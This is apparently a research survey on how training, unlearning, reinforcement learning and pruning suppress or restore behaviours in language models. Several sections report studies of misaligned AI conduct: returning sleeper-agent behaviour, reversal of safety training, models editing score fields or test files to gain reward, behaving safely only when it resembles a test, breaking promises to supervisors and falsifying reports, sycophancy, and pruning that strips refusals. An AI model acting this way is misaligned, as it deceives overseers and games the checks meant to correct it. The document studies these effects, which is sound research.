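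A model can also relearn a concept after the neurons associated with it are deleted. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then deleted the half of its neurons most closely associated with place names. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed names and false ones, dropped from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the model scored 0.915.

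The feature for place names reappeared in different neurons, often in earlier layers, and these neurons had tended to respond to related words before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" began to respond to "Damascus", and later responded to both its old words and its new ones. The lost feature had come to share neurons with related features, as superposition allows.

This is weaker evidence of survival than it looks, because the network could have learned the concept afresh. The retraining used labelled examples of the task that the deletion had damaged, and there was no control network that had never learned about places. In DistilGPT2, another small model, deleting random neurons lowered the score more (from 0.443 to 0.219) than deleting the neurons associated with places (from 0.434 to 0.385), so the method may not have found the neurons that mattered there.

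### Choosing a control for relearning

A network that has never had a behaviour may still learn it quickly because of everything else it has learned. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this with chess models that predict the next move. When a player's king is under attack, only a few moves are legal. Marosi and Antal removed the training signal only for these positions, then restored the signal later.

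The models had learned much of the skill from the rest of the games. Once the signal returned, they needed less than 1% of the training that a new network needs to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps that restart the optimizer. Comparing them with an untrained network would therefore make the skill look dormant, although these models had never been trained on it.

A better control is a model with the same general ability and the same starting score that was never trained on the skill. Compared with this control, removal does leave some trace of the skill. Chess models never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it. In models of chemical formulas, the ratio was between 4 and 11. For subject–verb agreement in ordinary text, it was only 0.8 to 2.7, but in that case the removal methods had not reduced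 the skill to the level of a model that never had it.

Some removed skills returned without any direct training. One of Marosi and Antal's removal methods trains the model to make the correct moves less likely. When they resumed training these models on all the other positions, the models assigned legal escapes 81% to 91% of the relevant probability within 12 steps. In the never-trained models, that share changed by less than three percentage points. This resembles the unexplained returns in the sleeper agent replication, and it suggests that a suppressed skill can share so many internal mechanisms with active skills that repairing the active skills also restores the suppressed one.

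Even true extinction may give limited protection, because models needed less training to acquire a skill as they improved at everything else. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual amount of code in the programming language Rust closed half the gap to a normal model with 2.1% of the training the normal model had needed.

Unlearning can also be judged against a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far other models' predictions were from those of such a model. On a standard unlearning benchmark, methods that suppress the unwanted answers ended up 0.7 to 1.2 away, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier predictions. Suppression can thus make an answer rarer than it would be in a model that had never learned it, while leaving the mechanism that produces it in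 place.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that, of the recovery methods tested, only updating the weights brought knowledge back. The result of a relearning test also depends on the data used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless sentences that resembled the forgotten ones in form restored them better than training on sentences about the same topic. With one unlearning method, sentences of similar form restored forgotten material after a few steps, while sentences on the same topic restored nothing even after many. Recovery depends on which features the new data activate, and topic predicts this poorly.

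### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo and colleagues tracked suppression and erasure in the same network. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language whose rules, at up to four levels, let every symbol expand into several interchangeable sequences. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only some of the rules. The network soon stopped using the omitted rules in its output, but when given text containing them, it still interpreted them correctly and treated them as equivalent to the remaining rules. This ability took orders of magnitude more steps to fade.

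Lowering the learning rate η delays erasure more than suppression. The time to suppress the output was proportional to 1/η, as expected from a steady push, while the time to lose the internal representation was proportional to 1/η², as expected from random movement. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing a behaviour therefore takes ten times as many steps and erasing it takes a hundred times as many, so the behaviour stays dormant for longer.

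To check that random movement caused the representations of deleted rules to fade, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped penalising those rules once they had become improbable enough. The representations still faded on the same schedule. This supports the prediction for inactive features and shows that the greater threat to them is incidental change to shared weights, which wore away the deleted rules without competition from the retained rules or any steady pressure against them.

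Weight decay makes the rules disappear sooner when the timescale of the decay, 1/(ηλ), is shorter than that of the random movement. In the fine-tuning example above, 1/(ηλ) is a million steps. A pull towards the pre-trained weights had the opposite effect and could preserve rules that would otherwise be deleted, while the output changed as quickly as before.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer trained on English and French. When they continued training it on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate after that. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before the deterioration, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. In open models that write code, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they found the same gap between suppression and erasure only in some cases, so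 the size of this gap in large models is uncertain.

### Do models drift back towards their pre-training?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes elasticity as a general reason why removed behaviours return. Elasticity is a model's tendency to revert to the behaviour it learned in pre-training whenever further training disturbs it. The paper treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. If further training adds a small new dataset, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. With 10,000 times as much pre-training text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text.

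The theorem applies to a model that fits all its datasets together. Fine-tuning usually trains the model on only the newest dataset, so the old data contribute nothing to the gradient unless someone replays them. A feature's growth rate in the competition equations also depends on the current data, regardless of how much text supported the feature in the past.

The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher safety or positivity scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall slowed as the models approached their original behaviour. Scores fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample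 Selection* (2026) describes this as a restoring force that grows with the distance from the pre-trained state.

Part of the pattern needs no such force. Suppose a model gives a safe answer with probability S, and training now shows it only the unsafe one. Under gradient flow on the standard loss, with one adjustable score that favours the safe answer, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = −S²(1 − S)

Safety falls at a rate of 0.144 at S = 0.6, 0.063 at S = 0.3 and 0.009 at S = 0.1, so it drops quickly and then levels off, even though this model has no pre-training to return to. The calculation doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended lower, because two curves that follow this equation never cross.

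The variety of the training examples may help explain how easily further fine-tuning reverses alignment. In the simplest version of the theory by Huang and colleagues, the force that reverses alignment grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words in aligned replies. The sum is 1 if these replies always use the same word and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. When they trained models on safety examples of varying diversity, the models with the most uniform examples lost their safety fastest, even when the models started out equally safe. If longer training also makes a model's responses more uniform, it could make the model's alignment easier to reverse. By the same logic, an undesired behaviour learned from varied examples should be harder to remove than one that always takes the same form.

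Other results count against a general pull towards pre-training. In the third stage of the misalignment experiment, models relearned faster after longer exposure, which would not happen if they had returned to their earlier state. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how harmless fine-tuning in several languages affects safety. In one run, fine-tuning raised the measured safety problem in Korean by 14.1 points, while random weight changes of the same size moved it by 0.3 and −0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If any disturbance made a model return towards its pre-trained state, the random changes should have done so too.

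The hostile phrase in the sleeper agent replication is a further counterexample, because it came from fine-tuning rather than pre-training, yet it returned when the researchers trained the pirate-style models to talk normally. Apparently, a model can fall back on any earlier mechanism that is still intact. Pre-trained mechanisms don't stay intact by themselves either. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the weights kept moving away from their pre-trained values long after the output had stopped changing, and their distance from those values grew roughly in proportion to √t.

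## Which behaviours does reinforcement learning spread or suppress?

Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset changes the features that the dataset activates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, and behaviours compete for probability. They compete in this way only on the same prompt, because the probabilities for each prompt add up to 100%.

### Selection that ignores rarity

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with one of several behaviours. Behaviour a has probability π_a and earns reward r_a, and the average reward is r̄ = Σ_b π_b r_b. Each behaviour has an adjustable score z_a, and a softmax makes π_a proportional to exp(z_a).

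The simplest case is training by natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move instead of how far the scores move. Each score then rises at the speed r_a − r̄, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

dπ_a/dt = π_a(r_a − r̄)

Soubki and colleagues credit Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) with connecting this equation to natural gradient learning.

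Writing out r̄ gives π_a(r_a − Σ_b r_b π_b), which is a Lotka–Volterra equation. Behaviour b slows the growth of every behaviour, including itself, by the same amount, r_b. Two behaviours with positive rewards therefore have a niche overlap ρ of exactly one and a fitness ratio of r1/r2. At that overlap, they cannot coexist stably, whatever their rewards. The invasion growth rate is r1 − r2 whether the newcomer makes up 1% of replies or one in a billion, so a behaviour gains no advantage from being rare. Two behaviours with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, like equally fit species with complete overlap.

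Ordinary gradient training spreads rare behaviours more slowly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this case, in which each score rises at the rate π_a(r_a − r̄). The extra factor π_a arises because a model gets little feedback on a behaviour it rarely produces. The table gives the time, calculated from each of the two rules, that a behaviour takes to reach half of all replies when its only competitor earns 1 less.

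| Starting share | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

Under ordinary gradient training, a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes almost ten times as long to spread. Geodesic proves that when two behaviours earn the same reward, the ratio of the more common one to the rarer one keeps growing as long as some worse behaviour exists. For example, suppose a model fails a task 90% of the time and succeeds by method A 6% of the time and by method B 4% of the time. By the time training has cut failures to 1%, method A accounts for about 91% of replies and method B for about 8%. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of A to B would have stayed at three to two.

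This resembles a priority effect, but it is permanent only if the rewards are equal. If they differ, an early lead for the worse-rewarded behaviour only delays the better-rewarded one. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly but can cheat on all of them, so honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If the model starts with 8% honest solutions, 2% cheating and 90% failures, the score for honest work initially rises three times as fast as the score for cheating. Once honest work dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and only cheating still earns more than the average. Training then slowly replaces honest work with cheating.

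Actual training estimates the gradient from a small sample of replies, so chance affects which behaviours spread. In Geodesic's simulations, runs began with equal shares of two equally rewarded behaviours, but different behaviours came to dominate different runs, especially when samples were small and steps were large. Some runs learned to cheat from starting points that led to honest work when there was no sampling noise. Geodesic presents these as toy models, not as evidence about language models, where one set of weights controls the replies to every prompt.

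### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its state at the start of reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is β·Σ_a π_a log(π_a/π_ref,a), where π_ref,a is the probability of behaviour a in the starting model and β sets the weight of the penalty. Under natural gradient, this replaces the reward of behaviour a with

r_a − β·log(π_a/π_ref,a)

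A behaviour that falls below its starting share now earns a bonus, and each further halving adds 0.69β to it. One that rises above its starting share pays a charge. Each behaviour thus limits itself more than it limits the others, so the penalty is a stabilizing mechanism. The bonus has no upper limit, so any behaviour that the starting model can produce has a positive invasion growth rate once it becomes rare enough. Training settles where the adjusted rewards are equal, which gives final shares proportional to

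π_ref,a·exp(r_a/β)

If a behaviour begins in 1% of replies and earns 1 less reward than the alternative, then at β = 0.5 its odds fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which leaves it in 0.14% of replies. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, and fewer than one reply in a million still shows it. Under the penalty, the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the difference in reward grows but never reaches zero, whereas Chesson's inequality sets a threshold beyond which a competitor disappears.

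Behaviours approach these shares slowly when the penalty is weak. The gap between the log-odds and their final value shrinks exponentially at rate β, so at β = 0.1 it shrinks by 63% in ten units of time. The behaviour then still appears in about 18 replies per million, compared with fewer than one per million without a penalty.

This protection may have little effect in practice for very rare behaviours. Training usually estimates the penalty from the replies it samples, so a behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample gets no bonus. As a behaviour becomes rarer, its bonus grows only logarithmically, while its chance of being sampled falls in proportion to its share of replies. A run that samples 100,000 replies would probably never include a behaviour found in one reply out of two million. The machinery that produces the behaviour could still be intact, in which case the behaviour is dormant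 rather than extinct.

The penalty also counteracts the advantage that common behaviours have. Methods A and B in the earlier example earn the same reward, so they would settle at their original ratio of three to two. But the penalty preserves whatever the starting model did, desirable or not, including behaviours that developers had hoped the reward would remove.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

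In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use this example to illustrate trait hitchhiking, in which training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward does not target it.

Their analysis starts from the average level T of some trait across a model's replies. Let s be the amount of the trait in one reply, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that reply's probability. Then

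ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω·Δs)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the replies that become more probable tend to have more of the trait. The transmission term measures how the trait score of the same reply changes. It is zero for traits measured from the text alone, but it can be non-zero for a feature inside the network, because the feature's direction may rotate.

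Suppose half of a model's replies are correct, and 40% of all replies include a table. Tables appear in 60% of the correct replies and 20% of the wrong ones. If one training step multiplies the probability of each correct reply by 1.2 and each wrong reply by 0.8, the share with tables rises from 40% to 44%, although the reward ignores tables. Under the replicator equation, the share keeps rising until every reply is correct and 60% have tables. It then stays at 60%, because all replies earn the same reward.

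To test the equation in a setting where every term is known, Soubki and colleagues built a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality score determined how likely an action was to earn a reward. They also gave some actions a trait that was not part of the reward, and varied its correlation with quality. Over 2,000 training steps, traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. The summed covariances matched these changes almost perfectly, as they must, because the equation is exact.

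With language models, they had to estimate the covariance from samples. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on the multiple-choice arithmetic questions with suggested answers, rewarding only correct answers. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group had no suggestions. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer.

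| Suggestions correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Averaged over the three runs, the estimated change differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on a scale where 1 means following every wrong suggestion.

The control runs learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so calculating would have earned more than copying even when 90% of the suggestions were right. Some runs copied anyway. Copying probably earned more at first, while the model was still poor at arithmetic.

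The training method may then have kept the model copying. It compares eight replies to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. If all eight copy the suggestion, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Training can't reinforce calculation if none of the replies use it. Soubki and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would produce a priority effect like the ones in Geodesic's simulations.

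A third experiment tracked features in a two-billion-parameter Qwen model while it learned to solve word problems. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on the twelfth layer and chose 15 of its 32,768 features: the five most positively correlated with reward at the start, the five most negatively correlated and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the later layers, so a given text always activated each feature by the same amount and the transmission term was zero. A feature could therefore become more active on average only if the model wrote more text that activated it.

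Over 20 training steps, features positively correlated with reward generally rose, negatively correlated ones generally fell, and the others stayed near their starting levels. The estimated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. In the example with tables, by contrast, the trait rises for as long as accuracy does. The features' correlation with reward must have weakened during training, so the starting correlation indicated the direction of the changes better than their size.

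Soubki and colleagues suggest suppressing a hitchhiking trait by subtracting λs from the reward. The covariance of the new reward with the trait is Cov(r, s) − λ·Var(s). This becomes negative when λ exceeds the difference in average reward between replies with and without the trait. In the example, 75% of the replies with tables are correct, compared with 33% of those without, so λ must exceed 0.42. A smaller penalty slows the spread of tables but doesn't reverse it. The λ required also changes as training changes the correlation between the trait and the reward.

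### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

The Price equation can explain a change only after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the probabilities that the model assigns after the training step. The close agreement in these experiments is therefore not successful prediction. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism. A forecast would need an additional rule for how the probabilities and their correlation with the trait change over many steps.

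The replicator equation is one such rule. It implies that after time t, the probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability times exp(rt), where r is the reply's reward. One could therefore sample the starting model's replies and calculate the future level of any output trait. The calculation assumes that each reply's probability changes independently of what the model learns from other prompts. The sycophancy experiment shows how that assumption can make forecasts unreliable. The same model, trained with equally accurate suggestions, became sycophantic in some runs and not in others, so a forecast made from the starting model could at best have given the probability that a run would produce sycophancy.

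Changes in the weights may be easier to forecast than changes in behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the dominant part of the weight change grows linearly during training, across 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating from a short early stretch sped up training by up to 2.5 times while retaining over 96% of reasoning performance. This result doesn't show that extrapolation can predict side effects, because a small difference in the weights could preserve reasoning and still change a rare behaviour.

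### Generalists and specialists

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of task, called environments. A behaviour learned in one environment can spread to others because the same weights are trained in all of them. Some behaviours, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, work only in a single environment, but others, possibly including reward-seeking, could work almost anywhere. A reward-seeking model represents the grader, the process that scores its output, and chooses its actions according to what the grader is likely to reward.

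*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a mathematical toy model to study when reward-seeking comes to dominate. The model compares the average reward from reward-seeking replies with that from replies based on local habits. Training makes the kind with the higher average reward more probable, and practice improves both. What is learned about reward-seeking transfers between environments, but local skills transfer little or not at all. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking can therefore dominate from a lower starting probability. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the conditions where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

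The earlier table suggests why. Suppose reward-seeking earns g more reward than local habits until the local habits catch up after a time τ. If what it learns in each of n environments transfers perfectly to the others, training strengthens it n times as fast, and it reaches half of all replies if n·g·τ exceeds the time in the table. With g·τ = 1 and ordinary gradient training, it needs about 54 environments when it starts at 1% of replies and about 506 when it starts at 0.1%. The number of environments needed is almost inversely proportional to the starting share, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line. Under natural gradient, five and seven environments would be enough, respectively, and the line would curve.

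Variety in training environments helps reward-seeking spread only if reward-seeking earns more than the skills specific to each environment, and does so for long enough. It doesn't help if the model masters those skills quickly. With a fixed amount of training, adding environments leaves less practice for each of those skills but just as much for a strategy that transfers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one.

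Reward-seeking transfers widely across tasks, but so do arithmetic and trying to do what the user asked. Varied training should therefore favour both reward-seeking and a sincere effort to help over narrow tricks. Which of those two it favours depends on the grader. If the grader always rewards what its designers intended, both earn the same reward, and selection can only favour whichever is more common.

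Geodesic describes three patterns of reasoning. The first usually fails, the second is aligned with the developers' aims, and the third behaves identically to the second in training but fails elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the second and third had indistinguishable success rates throughout training but generalized differently.

Real graders make mistakes, which gives reward-seeking a small advantage. Suppose it earns 0.02 more reward on average and begins at 1% of replies. With a penalty of β = 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, it settles at 1.2%. At β = 0.01 it reaches 7%, and at β = 0.001 it makes up almost all replies. These figures follow from the formula for final shares and assume that the rewards stay constant. They suggest that small grading errors can have large effects when the penalty is weak and training lasts long enough.

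### Evidence of reward-seeking in trained models

Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model is seeking reward when the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and a rival authority that wants the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction each one's grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the original model is.

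They applied this to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
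|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the grader was supposed to reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. At four points in the run, they tested the model on conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more often as the run went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in two of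 the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

The method gave sensible results on models with a known training history. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Redwood's researchers had the impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less strongly, and its average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

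These findings are consistent with the idea that training selects for reward-seeking, but they do not test the role of variety, because Højmark and colleagues studied a single run and did not compare narrow with varied training. The result may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the approach with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to refine the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. The two runs also differ in too many ways to show which condition matters.

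Removing reward-seeking by further training could be difficult. If developers penalize a bad reply, the model can become less likely to seek reward, or it can learn that the grader penalizes that kind of reply and keep seeking reward. Both changes raise the reward. Højmark and colleagues expect the second to limit how far safety training generalizes. In the Price equation, the selection term for reward-seeking is zero whenever reward-seeking replies are as likely as others to gain probability.

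### How long rewarded behaviours last

Researchers can study persistence more directly with shortcuts, because they can plant an opportunity to cheat and then track the cheating. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes. Models could earn more reward by behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests, by overstating their confidence in their answers, by copying text that raised an automatic score, or by editing a score field they could access. They often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to, and sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved.

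Shortcuts spread differently depending on whether they were common at the start. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models discovered some exploits by chance, earned a reward and then used them more. Where the automatic score favoured cheating from the beginning, cheating became dominant without a chance discovery. This fits the replicator equation, in which a behaviour needs some initial probability before selection can act on it.

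In several cases, but not all, shortcuts were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than by imitating another model's outputs. A possible reason is that reinforcement learning spreads a shortcut by displacing the model's own alternatives. The model may then produce honest solutions so rarely that later training by reward has little to reinforce. Under ordinary gradient training, an honest solution whose probability has fallen from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long to recover. The study did not establish that this displacement caused the difference.

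Reinforcement learning can spread desirable traits by the same route. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness, acceptance of correction and openness about the model's own reasoning, and found broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce the study in *Beneficial Trait RL*. OpenAI had not published its data, so they built their own training scenarios. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 512 replies per step.

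The trained model improved in subject areas outside its training data and on general alignment tests. It was also more resistant to prompts meant to make it adopt a harmful persona. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models and that they had less room to improve.

Selection would be slower when a model already shows the desired trait in nearly all its replies. Under the replicator equation, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a reply that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, the variance is 0.25 for a model that shows it half the time and 0.0475 for one that shows it 95% of the time. The second model would improve about a fifth as fast, even with equally good data.

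Resisting a hostile prompt is different from surviving further training. If later reinforcement learning neither rewards nor penalizes the beneficial trait directly, the replicator equation implies that the trait will spread or decline depending on how it correlates with the new reward. For example, as a model learns to write code, truthfulness should remain as common as before if truthful replies earn as much reward as others. It should decline if the model can exaggerate what its code does and still pass the tests, and if exaggerating helps it earn a higher score.

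## Which behaviours are lost when a network is pruned or distilled?

Further training can leave a behaviour dormant for a long time, because the weights that produce it stay in place. Pruning deletes weights, and distillation trains another network that may never have had those weights. Either method might therefore remove undesired behaviours that survive fine-tuning, but it can also remove behaviours that developers want to keep.

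### How pruning chooses what to delete

The simplest pruning method deletes the smallest weights. But a weight w that receives the input x contributes wx to the next layer, so even a large weight contributes little if its input is nearly always zero. Wanda, a widely used method, therefore scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, measured on a small sample of text called calibration data. Other methods estimate how much deleting each weight would raise the loss. Once training has levelled off, deleting a weight w raises the loss by about ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes.

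These criteria can disagree. Suppose weight A is 0.5 and its input has a typical size of 0.1, while weight B is 0.1 and its input has a typical size of 1. Pruning by weight size deletes B. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, so it deletes A, which scores 0.05 against 0.1 for B. A criterion based on the loss deletes B if no later layer uses what B contributes.

The choice of pruning criterion matters most for rare behaviours. A neuron that is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a root-mean-square value of 0.01. Wanda therefore scores its weights a hundred times lower than equally large weights on a neuron that is always 1. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes such a neuron, but Wanda should delete its weights early. Pruning by weight size alone should not delete them any earlier than other weights of the same size.

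### Pruning with and without retraining

One-shot pruning deletes weights in a single pass, so features don't grow or shrink in response to one another. The competition equations therefore don't apply, and the pruning criterion alone determines which weights are removed.

If the developer retrains the network afterwards, the remaining features compete for less capacity. The table shows what to expect, using the earlier formula for the best allocation of capacity and the same four features, first with two dimensions and then with one.

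| Importance | Capacity with two dimensions | Capacity with one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The most important feature loses 28% of its capacity and the third loses 87%. Features that seldom occur together can share a dimension with little loss, so the most vulnerable features should be less useful ones that are often active alongside stronger ones. This prediction comes from toy models. The pruning studies below can test it only indirectly, because none of them measured the usefulness and overlap of individual features.

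In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed the smallest weights gradually during training, which let the networks adapt. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly relative to overall accuracy.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly changed, out of 1,000 |
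|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so the result at 30% means little, but the one at 90% is clear. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

Hooker and colleagues also found that, at 90% pruning, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks on about a tenth of the test images. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of these affected images required telling closely related classes apart, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the other images. Features that separate two kinds of crab matter for few images and probably overlap with many other crab features, so the theory predicts that pruning would damage them. But the unpruned networks classified only 40%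 of the affected images correctly, and almost any disturbance to a network can change an answer that was barely right.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, then retrained them. After the layers were removed, the models kept at most 5% of their original score on calling software tools and at most 7% on mathematics. Retraining on a million words and word fragments, divided equally among six kinds of data, restored tool calling to between 54% and 97% of its original score, but mathematics to only between 15% and 38%.

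Much of what the models had learned about tool calling was probably still present but inactive, since the skill returned so quickly with retraining. However, Dhoka and colleagues did not compare the models with ones that had never learned the skill, and their retraining data resembled the tests. Mathematics was still improving after 4.5 times as much retraining, so a short retraining run could have made slow recovery look like permanent loss. In one model, the longer retraining raised mathematics from 15% to 34% of its original score, while tool calling fell from 93% to 77%. Competition for limited capacity would produce this pattern, but tool calling showed no such decline in the other three models.

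### Facts, reasoning and the choice of calibration data

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) applied one-shot pruning to six language models and measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. For trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, the limit was 30% to 40%. It rose to 50% to 60% when the prompt contained the answer, and to 70% when the prompt contained a made-up answer that the model was supposed to use instead of the true one.

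The same difference appeared between large and small models that developers trained separately, without pruning. A small model has to divide limited capacity among its features throughout training, so the theory does apply here. Each fact helps predict only a few texts, while the ability to use information from the prompt helps with nearly all of them. Recall of facts should therefore suffer first, and it did. But one-shot pruning produced the same pattern without any competition, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for the theory.

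A later comparison, *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), seems to show the opposite. After pruning with Wanda removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Part of this difference arises because the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so guessing earns points. On one test with four options, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so the model kept 66% of its score but only 43% of its advantage over guessing.

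On school mathematics problems, where guessing doesn't help, the compressed network kept 25% of its original score. Reasoning may be more fragile because errors accumulate. A ten-step solution succeeds 74% of the time if each step has a 97% chance of being right, but only 25% of the time if that chance falls to 87%.

Calibration data also affects what survives. When von Rad and colleagues pruned the same model with another method, SparseGPT, its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 36.9% if they calibrated on ordinary web text and 55% if they calibrated on mathematics and science questions. A developer can therefore protect an ability during one-shot pruning by including examples of it in the calibration data.

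### What pruning does to refusals

Refusal seems to depend on a small part of a language model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) found that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can compromise its safety, according to *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025). Those parameters were chosen because safety depends on them. Ordinary pruning, which aims to save computation, has had mixed effects on safety.

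In *Pruning for Protection* (2024), removing 10% to 30% of the weights made models more resistant to prompts designed to get around their refusals, while heavier pruning made them less safe. Refusals rose by 8.5% on average in the model that improved most. Von Rad and colleagues found that, with half the weights removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept its full safety score but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only about 77%. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, safety did not correlate with how much general ability survived (−0.04). In all four models that Dhoka and colleagues tested, removing layers reduced refusals of unsafe requests, from 66–97% to 29–51%.

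If refusal depends on few components, chance could explain some of this disagreement. Suppose pruning removes 30% of a model's attention heads at random. If refusal depends on a single head, it disappears in 30% of cases and is unharmed in the rest. If it depends equally on a hundred heads, it loses about 30 of them every time. Different measures of safety also contribute to the disagreement, because a model too damaged to write a useful answer can look safe. In Qwen, a more rigid pruning pattern damaged general ability more but resulted in a higher safety score.

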